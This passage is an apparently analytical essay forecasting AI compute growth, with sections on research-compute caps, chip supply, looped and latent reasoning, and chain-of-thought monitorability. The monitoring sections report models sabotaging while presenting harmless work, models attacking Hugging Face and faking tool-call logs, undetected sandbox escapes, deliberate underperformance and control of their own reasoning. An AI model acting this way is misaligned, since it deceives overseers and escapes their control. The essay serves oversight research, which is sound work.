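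Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up stronger rules. They say they are not very confident in any one detail.

A much cruder calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting research from 64% of the chips to 15% reduces its computation by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total computation grows 3.55x a year, research under the cap will reach any given amount of computation about 14 months later than it otherwise would. This calculation ignores human researchers, whose number the cap doesn't change, and any speedup in research from better AI. The agreement is therefore partly luck.

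The cap itself creates a stored gain. The chips that leave research go to customers and safety work, and the company could take them back as soon as the rule ended. In the example, research's share of the chips would rise from 19% to 64%, a 3.4x increase that would normally take almost a year. Lifting a 15% cap would give a 4.3x increase. Nothing new would have to be built, though contracts with customers might slow the change.

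The 3.4x increase is in research computation, and capability would rise more slowly. Under Tadepalli's formula, software progress would be 1.7 times as fast with the same researchers. If AI systems did all the research labour and their number also rose 3.4x, progress would be 3.4 times as fast. The chips would therefore matter more if the cap ended after AI had taken over most research.

The cap covers both experiments and large training runs. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a limit on training runs alone would let better methods accumulate unused, allowing a burst of progress when the limit ended. Limiting experiments as well means that researchers discover fewer of those methods.

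### How much would a cap restrain?

Companies could get around a cap on chip-hours by making their research programs more efficient. A company that raised utilisation from 40% to 50% would get 1.25 times as much computation from the same 15%, and an auditor would find nothing wrong. Companies could also use outside computation that doesn't appear in their logs, or class capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen believe that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's chips, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, or 1.4 times as much.

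Many good ideas may not need much computation. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computation went into 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and doubts that limits on computation alone would achieve much. The requirements of the more demanding improvements doubled each year. The leading companies' computation has grown faster than that, so a limit set at a fixed percentage of their computation would allow more such experiments every year.

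Tadepalli is more optimistic about limits on research computation. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is less than half once the growth in research computation is fully counted, which would make a cap on that computation more effective.

Researchers also disagree about where chips for safety research should come from. Larsen and Dean would take them from capability research and give most of the freed chips to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a policy that takes them from customers instead. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75%, this policy reduced it to 51%, within one percentage point of the result for the best rule tested that also cut capability research. But the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, and delay is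 Larsen and Dean's main aim for a cap.

### Renting other companies' chips

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working supply of AI chips at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half. The rest ran smaller companies' models, open models, recommendation systems and other software.

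OpenAI's computation grew about 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, so its share rose by a third each year. If two companies that together hold a 20% share keep up that pace, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. Their share can grow at most 5x, and as it nears that limit, their computation growth has to slow to the growth rate of the world's supply.

This gain can arrive in large steps. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic probably had a little over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 alone added nearly 30% to that total without anyone making a new chip. Such deals are getting more expensive, since the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in 2026.

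Keeping old chips in service longer helps much less. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that rents are rising for four-year-old H100s, which people had expected owners to replace after three to five years. But when the world's computation triples every year, chips more than four years old provide only about 1/81 of it.

### Where 3.55x and 1.4x come from

Nesov's 2025 essay derives its growth rates from the training systems of successive generations:

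| Year | Chips | Total FLOP per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 (projected) | – | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

The first three rows show a roughly 160-fold increase in four years, or about 3.55x a year. This came from cheaper computation and higher spending on the largest system. In 2024, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second of 16-bit computation cost about $45,000, including the buildings and networks. In 2026, about $55,000 bought 2.5 × 10¹⁵, or $22,000 for the same amount. The price had halved in two years, so a dollar bought about 1.4x as much computation each year as the year before. The cost of the largest system rose about 2.35x a year.

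At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the first borderline plausible and the second probably impossible unless AI became far more capable and profitable. Once spending stops rising, only the 1.4x from cheaper computation remains. From 2022 to 2028 the systems grow about 2,000-fold, and at 1.4x a year the next 2,000-fold increase takes

ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22 years

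which is why Nesov put it around 2050. His later estimates for individual models are lower, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 instead of 4 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁸. They still imply growth of about 3.9x a year between those dates, so the revision doesn't bring the slowdown forward.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rate of time horizons. In this model, a fall in computation growth from 3.55x to 1.4x would lengthen the doubling time of time horizons from three months to about 11. The model assumes that better methods depend on computation for experiments. It excludes the possibility that AI systems doing AI research accelerate progress without more chips, in which case a slowdown in spending would matter much less.

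### Dean's higher estimate

Under Nesov's essay, Romeo Dean, who later co-wrote the proposal for a cap, divided the growth differently. He counted computation per unit of chip area, the area of AI chips produced and the share used in one training run:

1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5 ≈ 3.3x a year

The share can't rise above 100%, so it eventually stops growing. Production has also had a one-time gain, growing quickly because AI could take over factory capacity that served other products. Once both gains run out, Dean expects growth of 1.3x a year from production and 1.2x from better chips, or 1.56x in total. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22.

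Nesov reached almost the same figure by assuming spending grows 1.1x a year after the slowdown, since 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54. But he expects a slump in the early 2030s followed by faster growth, rather than a steady rise. Another commenter thought both estimates might be too high, because chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so chips could improve more slowly once sales level off. Nesov replied that the long trend in price has continued through many changes in what drove it, though he treats it as a starting point for forecasts, not a certainty.

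### Margins and factory capacity

Buyers could get more chips for the same money if they avoided part of the chip makers' profit margin. Nesov's upper estimate is that this avoidable margin makes up about 62% of a training system's cost, assuming that 90% of the price of an H100 server is profit. Removing all of it would let the same money buy 2.6 times as many chips, equivalent to 34 months of growth at 1.4x a year. According to a later comment under the essay, NVIDIA's margin is only about 25% of a data centre's cost. Removing that would buy 1.33 times as many chips, equivalent to 10 months of growth at the same rate.

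The lower figure is probably more accurate for new systems because it comes from a newer breakdown that includes the buildings. Google already avoids some of NVIDIA's margin by designing its own chips. Margins are more likely to fall when demand weakens than during a shortage, so this gain may arrive after spending has slowed and soften the slowdown.

Factory capacity offered more room for growth. Dean estimated in 2025 that AI used 5–10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips, so AI's share could grow by at most 10x to 20x. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that AI is commonly expected to take most of the world's advanced chip production by 2030. If its share reaches 50% that year, it will have grown 1.4x to 1.6x a year since 2025 and could at most double again. Memory has less room, because AI may already use half of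 production.

### Longer waits for bigger projects

Money can't buy all of this at once. Epoch AI's essay on lead times estimates the wait at different levels of investment:

| What the company needs | Investment in computation | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
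| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The wait grows by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in scale. Investors want to see how one generation of models sells before they pay for the next, so longer waits mean slower growth. Growing at 2.2x a year, OpenAI's $15 billion of computation would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for waiting moves that to about 2035. The adjustment is uncertain, since elsewhere the essay estimates eight months per tenfold increase and calls four months plausible. Some projects are also much faster than the table suggests. For example, xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days.

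Spending shows no such slowdown yet. OpenAI's president said the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Both companies have grown this fast partly because they can rent capacity that others have already built or ordered.

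Anthropic can't keep growing 4x a year for long. It now spends close to $40 billion a year, and two more years at that rate would take its spending to $640 billion. Companies together were investing nearly $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centres in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies have no more chips to take over from other users, growing 4x a year would require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year.

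### Investors and voters in late 2026

Investors increasingly doubt that AI will earn enough to pay for this growth. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Share prices fell in November, wiping out about $3 trillion of market value. Some investors blamed the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, but MacCarthy and Klaus point out that AI shares had already been falling and think overinvestment is the more likely cause.

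Local opposition is a separate obstacle. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and by one estimate 41% of planned capacity in the United States is in states that support a pause. MacCarthy and Klaus expect scarcer capacity to lead AI companies to use less of it for training new models and more for serving customers, which brings in revenue. That would shift chip use in the same direction as Larsen and Dean's cap, but without an audit, and a company could reverse the shift whenever it thought a new model was worth the lost sales.

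Neither development will much affect the supply of chips in 2027, because companies have already ordered the hardware and started building the data centres. A large data centre takes one to three years to build, so most of the projects that voters stopped in November 2026 would have opened between late 2027 and 2029. If developers can't find other sites, a shortage of space for chips will begin at about the same time as the shortage of money that Nesov predicted.

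## Reasoning that is not written out in words

Chips and data centres limit how much computation a developer can buy, but changing how a model uses computation while it reasons could also improve its capability. Today's models do much of their reasoning by writing text and reading it back. A model that kept more of that reasoning in internal numbers might make more progress with each step, but people couldn't read those steps.

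### The token bottleneck

When a language model processes a token, each layer turns a long list of numbers, the internal state, into a new list. If the list has 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, the state takes up about 131,000 bits. After the last layer, the model chooses one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, that choice carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, about 1/8,000 as many as the state holds.

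This comparison exaggerates the loss. Much of the state is probably redundant, and the model can retrieve intermediate results from earlier tokens through the KV cache. But information from the cache can only move upwards through the layers, so a result that requires every layer can return to the first layer only as a token. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore do up to 100,000 layers of work in sequence, but after every 100 layers the result has to pass through a token that people can read. The text it writes is its chain of thought (CoT), and researchers sometimes call reasoning that bypasses this text "neuralese".

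### Designs that pass on more

In continuous latent reasoning, the model uses its final internal state as the next input instead of choosing a token. Coconut, an early version from 2024, trained a model on worked solutions, replacing the first written step with continuous ones, then the first two, and so on, while the model learned to predict the remaining text. CODI (2025) trained one model to solve each problem both with written steps and with continuous steps. It also trained the model to bring its internal state just before the answer in the continuous version closer to its state at the same point in the written version.

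A looped model runs the same block of layers several times before it outputs each token. The full state passes from one loop to the next, but only the usual token and cache pass to the next position. Developers can train it with ordinary pretraining, using either a fixed number of loops or a random number, which trains the model to work at several depths.

A model with persistent memory keeps a set of numbers that it updates throughout a task, as LSTM networks did. Training has to run these updates one after another and then trace errors back through them. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from September 2026, considers this more worrying than looping because hidden reasoning can build up over an entire task. One commenter expects models that keep learning after release to need something like persistent memory.

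### From GPT-2 to 20 billion parameters

Coconut's developers tested it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On grade-school mathematics, the model scored 34% with Coconut and 43% with written reasoning, but Coconut used about 8 steps instead of 25. On logic puzzles that required planning, the model scored 97% with Coconut and 78% with written reasoning, perhaps because a continuous state can represent several possible next steps at once. CODI matched written reasoning on the mathematics problems at the same model size, with about a third as many steps.

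Later work trains the silent steps in other ways. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes NF-CoT, which compresses written reasoning into a set of numbers and learns a probability distribution over them. That could make reinforcement learning easier, because it works by making good attempts more probable. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* itself replaces the sequence of silent steps with a fixed workspace that a looped model refines all at once. Small looped models have solved Sudoku, mazes and the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, but these are narrow tasks.

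Looped models have come closer to ordinary language models in size. Most of these figures come from a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the September essay:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro | 2025 | Up to 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Loopie | 2026 | 20 billion, 2 billion active | 2 |

Huginn kept improving on some reasoning tests with more loops, and Ouro reportedly matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters. But the largest model uses the fewest loops. In another 2026 experiment, a plain looped model with 318 million parameters got worse between 3 and 6 loops and failed completely at 9. A more stable version could train with 12 loops.

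### A frontier model with looped layers

One frontier model does use such a design. In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra consists of looped layers. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, added that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The September essay guesses from this that Astra uses three or four loops.

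Looping a model's layers doesn't by itself hide its chain of thought. Raschka, who writes technical explainers on language models, points out that looped layers do extra computation before each token, as additional ordinary layers would. A 32-layer model looped twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model.

The difference is that developers can change the number of loops after training. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, warned that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the method and taking it further.

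### What holds these designs back

Continuous reasoning and persistent memory make training slower. Ordinary pretraining processes all the tokens of a text at once, but each silent step takes its input from the step before, so the steps must run in order. This matters less in reinforcement learning, where models generate their attempts one token at a time anyway. The September essay suggests that looped designs may be spreading now because computation has shifted towards reinforcement learning.

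Looped layers can still process a whole text at once, but they add arithmetic. The essay also cites a result in which running a block twice made a model perform like one with 1.38 times as many parameters. If the block were the whole network, running it twice would double the arithmetic, while an ordinary model of the larger size would need only 1.38 times as much. The looped model would save memory, however, because 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like 10 trillion. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. Because looping adds arithmetic, a saving that large would have to come from a smaller network or from writing fewer tokens.

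Researchers had long found that multiplying the parameters worked better than multiplying the loops by the same factor. Loopie's developers say they have overcome this, but with only two loops. No published comparison shows a clear advantage for looping at frontier scale.

Developers also have a reason to hold back, since many want to keep reading what their models write. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

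### Why readable reasoning helps oversight

In 2025, researchers from several AI companies and research groups argued for keeping reasoning readable (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They pointed out that RL normally rewards the final answer and leaves the reasoning ungraded, so a model may write down things that training has taught it to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A second AI system can read the reasoning and raise an alarm. The researchers called this monitoring imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

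OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined cases in which a model continued an act of sabotage that it had reasoned about earlier. AISI found that in 65% of these cases, Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless, so anyone who read only the presentation would have missed the sabotage. The rate for two earlier Claude models was 5–8%.

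Readable reasoning also helps investigators after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened. The models had also faked some of the tool calls in their records. Greenblatt argued that models capable of much more silent reasoning could have invented an elaborate false account without leaving signs in their text.

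### Monitoring is already getting harder

AISI tracks the properties that make monitoring possible, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several are weakening. AISI had predicted this in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews. The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says some of the decline has been faster than AISI predicted.

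Unwritten reasoning shows the largest change. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of the AISI report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. AISI warned when it first tested Astra that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

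AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that monitoring a model's actions could replace reading its reasoning.

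Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little such control, and welcomed the finding, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Researchers measure this control by telling a model to follow a rule about its reasoning, such as leaving out a certain subject, and counting how often it succeeds. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rate rose from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra, according to system-card figures quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

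OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and, when instructed to, can deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When Astra worked on a secret mathematics problem alongside its main task, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected this.

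OpenAI attributes the decline to greater intelligence rather than to the loops. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that this is the full explanation, because the drop was larger than earlier trends implied. The September essay cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers double the length of problem a model can solve silently. At that rate, increasing the length from 6 minutes to 40 would take about twice as many layers. Pachocki's statement is compatible with Astra being about twice as deep as GPT-4, but OpenAI hasn't published how Astra's depth compares with its immediate predecessors'. The essay also predicts that a loop would help less than a new layer.

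Avoiding loops would not be enough to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models get better at unwritten reasoning with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, which means better prediction of text. Nearly every improvement in pretraining lowers perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all frontier laboratories to publish how closely perplexity and unwritten reasoning are related in their models.

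### How much is written reasoning worth?

A chain of thought can leave out what produced the answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers put hints in questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the times it used one. If written reasoning is often incomplete, giving it up would be a smaller loss than it seems, though still a loss, because a monitor can catch misbehavior from a partial account if the model writes down something incriminating during a long task. So far, models usually have to write when a task is hard.

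Developers may also be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less readable. The method avoids training against a monitor, which could teach a model to hide things.

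Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text could eventually make silent reasoning readable. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) that this translation was proving tractable and that the company already ran monitors based on it. They were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer that gave up readable reasoning now would rely on a replacement that isn't yet reliable enough.

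### Uncertain size, possibly sudden arrival

This gain is harder to estimate than any hardware gain. One reader of the Loopie paper estimates that Loopie computes about 30% faster than an equivalent model without loops. A 1.3x gain equals about 2.5 months of growth in computation at 3.55x a year, or 9 months at 1.4x. Coconut and CODI needed about a third as many reasoning steps. The same saving in a large model would let it reason at length with much less computation, but nobody has shown that large models can achieve it. It is also unclear whether the gain has an upper limit, although early experiments suggest that extra loops soon stop helping.

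The gain could arrive suddenly. If a developer has trained a model to use many loops but released it with few, changing a setting would deliver the gain within minutes. If not, a little more training might be enough. Huginn rarely ran 64 loops in training, yet it could use them afterwards. Other looped models behaved unpredictably when run with more loops than they had used in training. Continuous reasoning or persistent memory would probably have to wait for a new training run.

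### Checking a promise not to use it

Outsiders can inspect the design of an open-weight model, but they learned about Astra's loops from a news report. A promise to limit reasoning outside text would first need a numerical threshold. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, has proposed that a model still reasons mainly in text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in sequence without passing through words. He estimates that GPT-3 performed about 400 for each token, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and stay within the limit. Geoffrey Irving objects that only a very low limit on depth restrains a network, and that a limit in the hundreds of layers would be meaningless.

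An auditor with access to the model could check how many loops it normally uses and how much performance improves, if at all, with more loops, including after a small amount of further training. The auditor could also measure the longest problems the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, which matters for oversight whatever the architecture. Outsiders can't run that test on Astra, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a mode without reasoning.

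Some tools and rules for checking monitorability exist. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of most of its test datasets. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the EU's code of practice, developers include an assessment of monitorability in a filing to the AI Office. But Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, notes that outside evaluators see chains of thought only when developers choose to share them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has called for an industry standard with detailed technical specifications.

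Even a thorough audit of one model can't show that the company has no others. Larsen and Dean count avoiding neuralese among the safeguards that make AI development less efficient, so a company would have an incentive to break the rule against neuralese on some of its chips and hide this. The audited logs of chip use that Larsen and Dean describe would help, because an inspector could match every large training job to a model whose design the company had disclosed.

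## The gains compared, combined and dated

Of the eight gains, reasoning outside text is the hardest for outsiders to see, and faster memory is the easiest, because manufacturers announce it years ahead. The table compares all eight for a leading developer in late 2026. All the dates are judgements. Figures are marked M if measured, C if calculated from specifications or a formula, and J if they rest largely on someone's judgement.

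| Gain | What remains | How it arrives | Lead time | Likely years | Trigger | Who can use it | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 1.1x (M) to 2x (C) in training speed over 8 bits | One step per training run | Months | 2026–2028 | Company decision, once it has the chips | Owners of Blackwell or Rubin chips | Rarely |
| Sparser models | 1.3x to 1.8x in pretraining (J) | In stages | One large run, after new racks | 2028–2029 | Hardware generation | Developers with very large scale-up systems | In open models only |
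| Memory bandwidth | 1.4x to 2.75x in output speed from GB200 to Rubin (C), then about 2x in bandwidth (J) | One step per chip generation | Years | 2026–2029 | Hardware generation | Buyers with supply contracts | Yes, years ahead |
| Links between chips | 4x in servable model size, then 1.3x to 5.3x (C) | One step per rack design | One to two years | 2027–2029 | Hardware generation | Buyers of the new racks | Yes |
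| Run-time computation | Up to 33x in spending per task (C) | Suddenly for one user, gradually for the world | Minutes | From now on | User's decision | Anyone who can pay | No, though the provider could |
| Reinforcement learning | 1x to 4x in RL computation (J) | Over several months | Months | 2026–2027 | Company decision | Leading developers | Only through test results |
| Chips owned or rented | 1.3x in research computation within a company (J), up to 5x by renting (C) | In large steps | Weeks to months | 2026–2030 | Company decision | Companies with enough money | Leases yes, internal shifts no |
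| Reasoning outside text | About 1.3x (J), ceiling unknown | Possibly in one step | Minutes to one training run | Any time | Research discovery | Developers who train their own models | Not in closed models |

The largest numbers are the easiest to misread. The 33x for run-time computation is an increase in spending, which under Redwood Research's assumption would let a model handle tasks only about three times as long. The 5x from renting is ordinary growth in one company's computation, and it adds nothing to the world's supply because the company takes that computation from others.

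Only the 1.1x gain from lower precision comes from direct comparisons of training runs, and it is far below the 2x calculated from the chips' specifications. Such calculations leave out whatever becomes the next bottleneck, so most of the other calculated figures probably also overstate what developers will get.

### Why the sizes don't multiply

Lower precision and faster memory both shorten the time a chip spends reading memory. Suppose a model takes 10 ms to generate a token, 8 ms for reading memory and 2 ms for everything else. Rubin's memory, 2.75 times as fast as GB200's, would cut the total to 4.9 ms, a gain of 2.0x. Storing each number in half as many bits would alone cut it to 6 ms, a gain of 1.7x. Multiplying the two gains gives 3.4x, but both changes together would cut the total to 3.5 ms, a gain of 2.9x. The other 2 ms would then be more than half the total, so no further improvement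 in memory could double the speed.

Sparsity uses up memory that other gains save. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights frees three-quarters of the memory they occupied. An operator can use that memory to serve more requests, or a developer can fill it with more experts, but the same memory can't do both. Nesov's 240-trillion-parameter model for 2028 needs 120 TB for its weights even at 4 bits each.

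All the gains in pretraining also draw on the same supply of text. The optimal number of training tokens grows with the square root of computation, so a developer who gets 1.5x as much computation from 4-bit arithmetic wants 1.22x as much data. In Nesov's 2028 example, that would raise the shortage of unique data from 4.5x to 5.5x.

More efficient inference helps only where results are limited by the number of tokens generated. It does not speed up pretraining itself, which uses existing text. In reinforcement learning, it speeds up the model's attempts but not the updates to its weights. If a company uses 30% of its total training chip time to generate attempts, doubling the generation speed saves 15% of the total, a gain of 1.18x.

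Multiplying published gains together can overstate their combined effect. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates gains of about 7x for mixtures of experts and 4.8x to 7x for sparse attention, which multiply to between 34x and 49x. But it ties the benefit of sparse attention to very long texts. In the earlier example of pretraining on sequences of 8,192 tokens, comparing tokens takes about 11% of the arithmetic. Cutting that arithmetic by a factor of 7 speeds up the run by 1.10x, so the two gains together come to 7.7x.

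They also compare DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million and performed about as well or worse. The 11x ratio includes the effects of the mixture of experts, lower precision, compressed attention and every other difference between the two models. If the mixture of experts accounted for a factor of 7, everything else combined accounted for a factor of only 1.6. The comparison is rough because the companies used different chips and data.

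Measuring the whole step at once is safer. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) does this in effective compute, and allows a team with the older model's algorithms about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. The team needs that time because a method tuned for a small run can look worse than it is when scaled up without changes.

### A rough total for training

Nobody can yet measure how large the gains that developers haven't used would be, so any total is an estimate. Four of the gains would get more from a training run without more chips: lower precision (1.1x to 2x), sparsity (1.3x to 1.8x), better-tuned programs (up to 1.25x) and looped layers (up to 1.3x). Multiplied together, they give 1.4x to 5.9x.

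When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements, the total gain was only about two-thirds of the product of the separate gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. Applying the same discount here leaves a combined gain of 1.3x to 3.3x. That equals 2 to 11 months of growth in computation at 3.55x a year, or 9 to 42 months at 1.4x a year. The discount comes from very small models and a different set of improvements, so the range is only a rough estimate of the likely total.

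This total leaves out reinforcement learning because expanding it further costs money. If RL costs a quarter as much as pretraining, a fourfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training 1.6x. By Ord's conversion, that increase is worth 1.6x as much pretraining, but spending the same money directly on pretraining would buy 1.75x as much. On those figures, the cheap part of the catch-up is already over. By the more optimistic conversion from the commenter on Ord's essay, the increase is worth 2x to 2.5x as much pretraining, so it would still be a good use of the money.

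### From 2026 to 2028

Nesov's estimate for the leading models of 2026 and 2028 shows how a combined gain shrinks. Pretraining computation rises about 15x, because the power for the run increases tenfold and newer chips do about 1.5 times as much computation per watt. Going from 8x to 30x sparsity doubles the compute multiplier, so

15 × 2 = 30

Because the 2028 model is short of unique data, Nesov guesses that perhaps 20x survives.

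At 15x every two years, a 2x gain is worth about six months. If the whole loss from 30x to 20x counts against sparsity, sparsity contributes only two and a half months. More chips and power account for most of the step, and sparsity adds a modest amount.

Nesov counts 8-bit arithmetic at both dates, so lower precision contributes nothing to the 15x. Training the 2028 model in 4 bits might add up to another 1.5x, though a worse data shortage would reduce that gain. The estimate also leaves out RL and run-time computation. Nesov suggests that the 2028 model might surpass the 2026 model by about as much as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 surpasses Claude Sonnet 4.5.

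### What releases each gain

Faster memory, larger scale-up systems and any arithmetic below 4 bits will come with new generations of hardware. Much higher sparsity also has to wait for that hardware, because a developer has little reason to train a model too large to serve at a useful speed. These gains depend on each other, so if NVIDIA's Kyber rack is delayed, most of the gain from sparsity will be delayed too for companies that rely on NVIDIA. The new memory can still arrive on time in the older rack.

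A company can obtain other gains whenever it chooses. It can train in 4 bits on Blackwell chips it already has, move chips from serving customers to research, rent another company's data centre or give RL a larger share of its budget. Users can also buy more run-time computation at any time. Competition or a shortage of money can prompt several of these decisions at once.

Research discoveries are the least predictable trigger. Continuous reasoning needs one before it can work in large models. Smaller discoveries would raise the limits on gains already in use. Examples include a reliable way to train every layer in 4 bits and a way to train sparse models on repeated data without harming them.

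| Year | What should arrive | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4-bit training on Blackwell; RL approaching pretraining in cost; the first Rubin racks | Caution about expensive runs |
| 2027 | Rubin racks in large numbers, with room for models of about 83 trillion parameters | The memory shortage |
| 2028 | HBM4E in wide use; the first Kyber racks; sparsity rising towards 30x | The Kyber midplane, scarce data, tighter finance |
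| 2029 | HBM5; perhaps the first memory stacked on processors; Kyber racks plentiful if they were late | Heat, cost and manufacturing yields |
| 2030–2031 | Little left of most gains on the list | – |

The clustering in 2027–2029 comes mostly from hardware, so outsiders can foresee it. By Nesov's figures, growth is much slower afterwards. Pretraining computation rises only 11x between the models of 2028 and 2031, sparsity stays at 30x, and the shortage of unique data grows to 15x. He estimates that this step is about 1.5 times smaller on a logarithmic scale than the one from 2026 to 2028, and it takes three years instead of two. Effective compute would therefore grow about 1.9x a year, down from about 4.5x, unless researchers find something new.

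### Is research already speeding up?

Faster discoveries could make this timetable wrong, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research. The best evidence on how much they speed it up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, staffing, surveys and training computation at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study.

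The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

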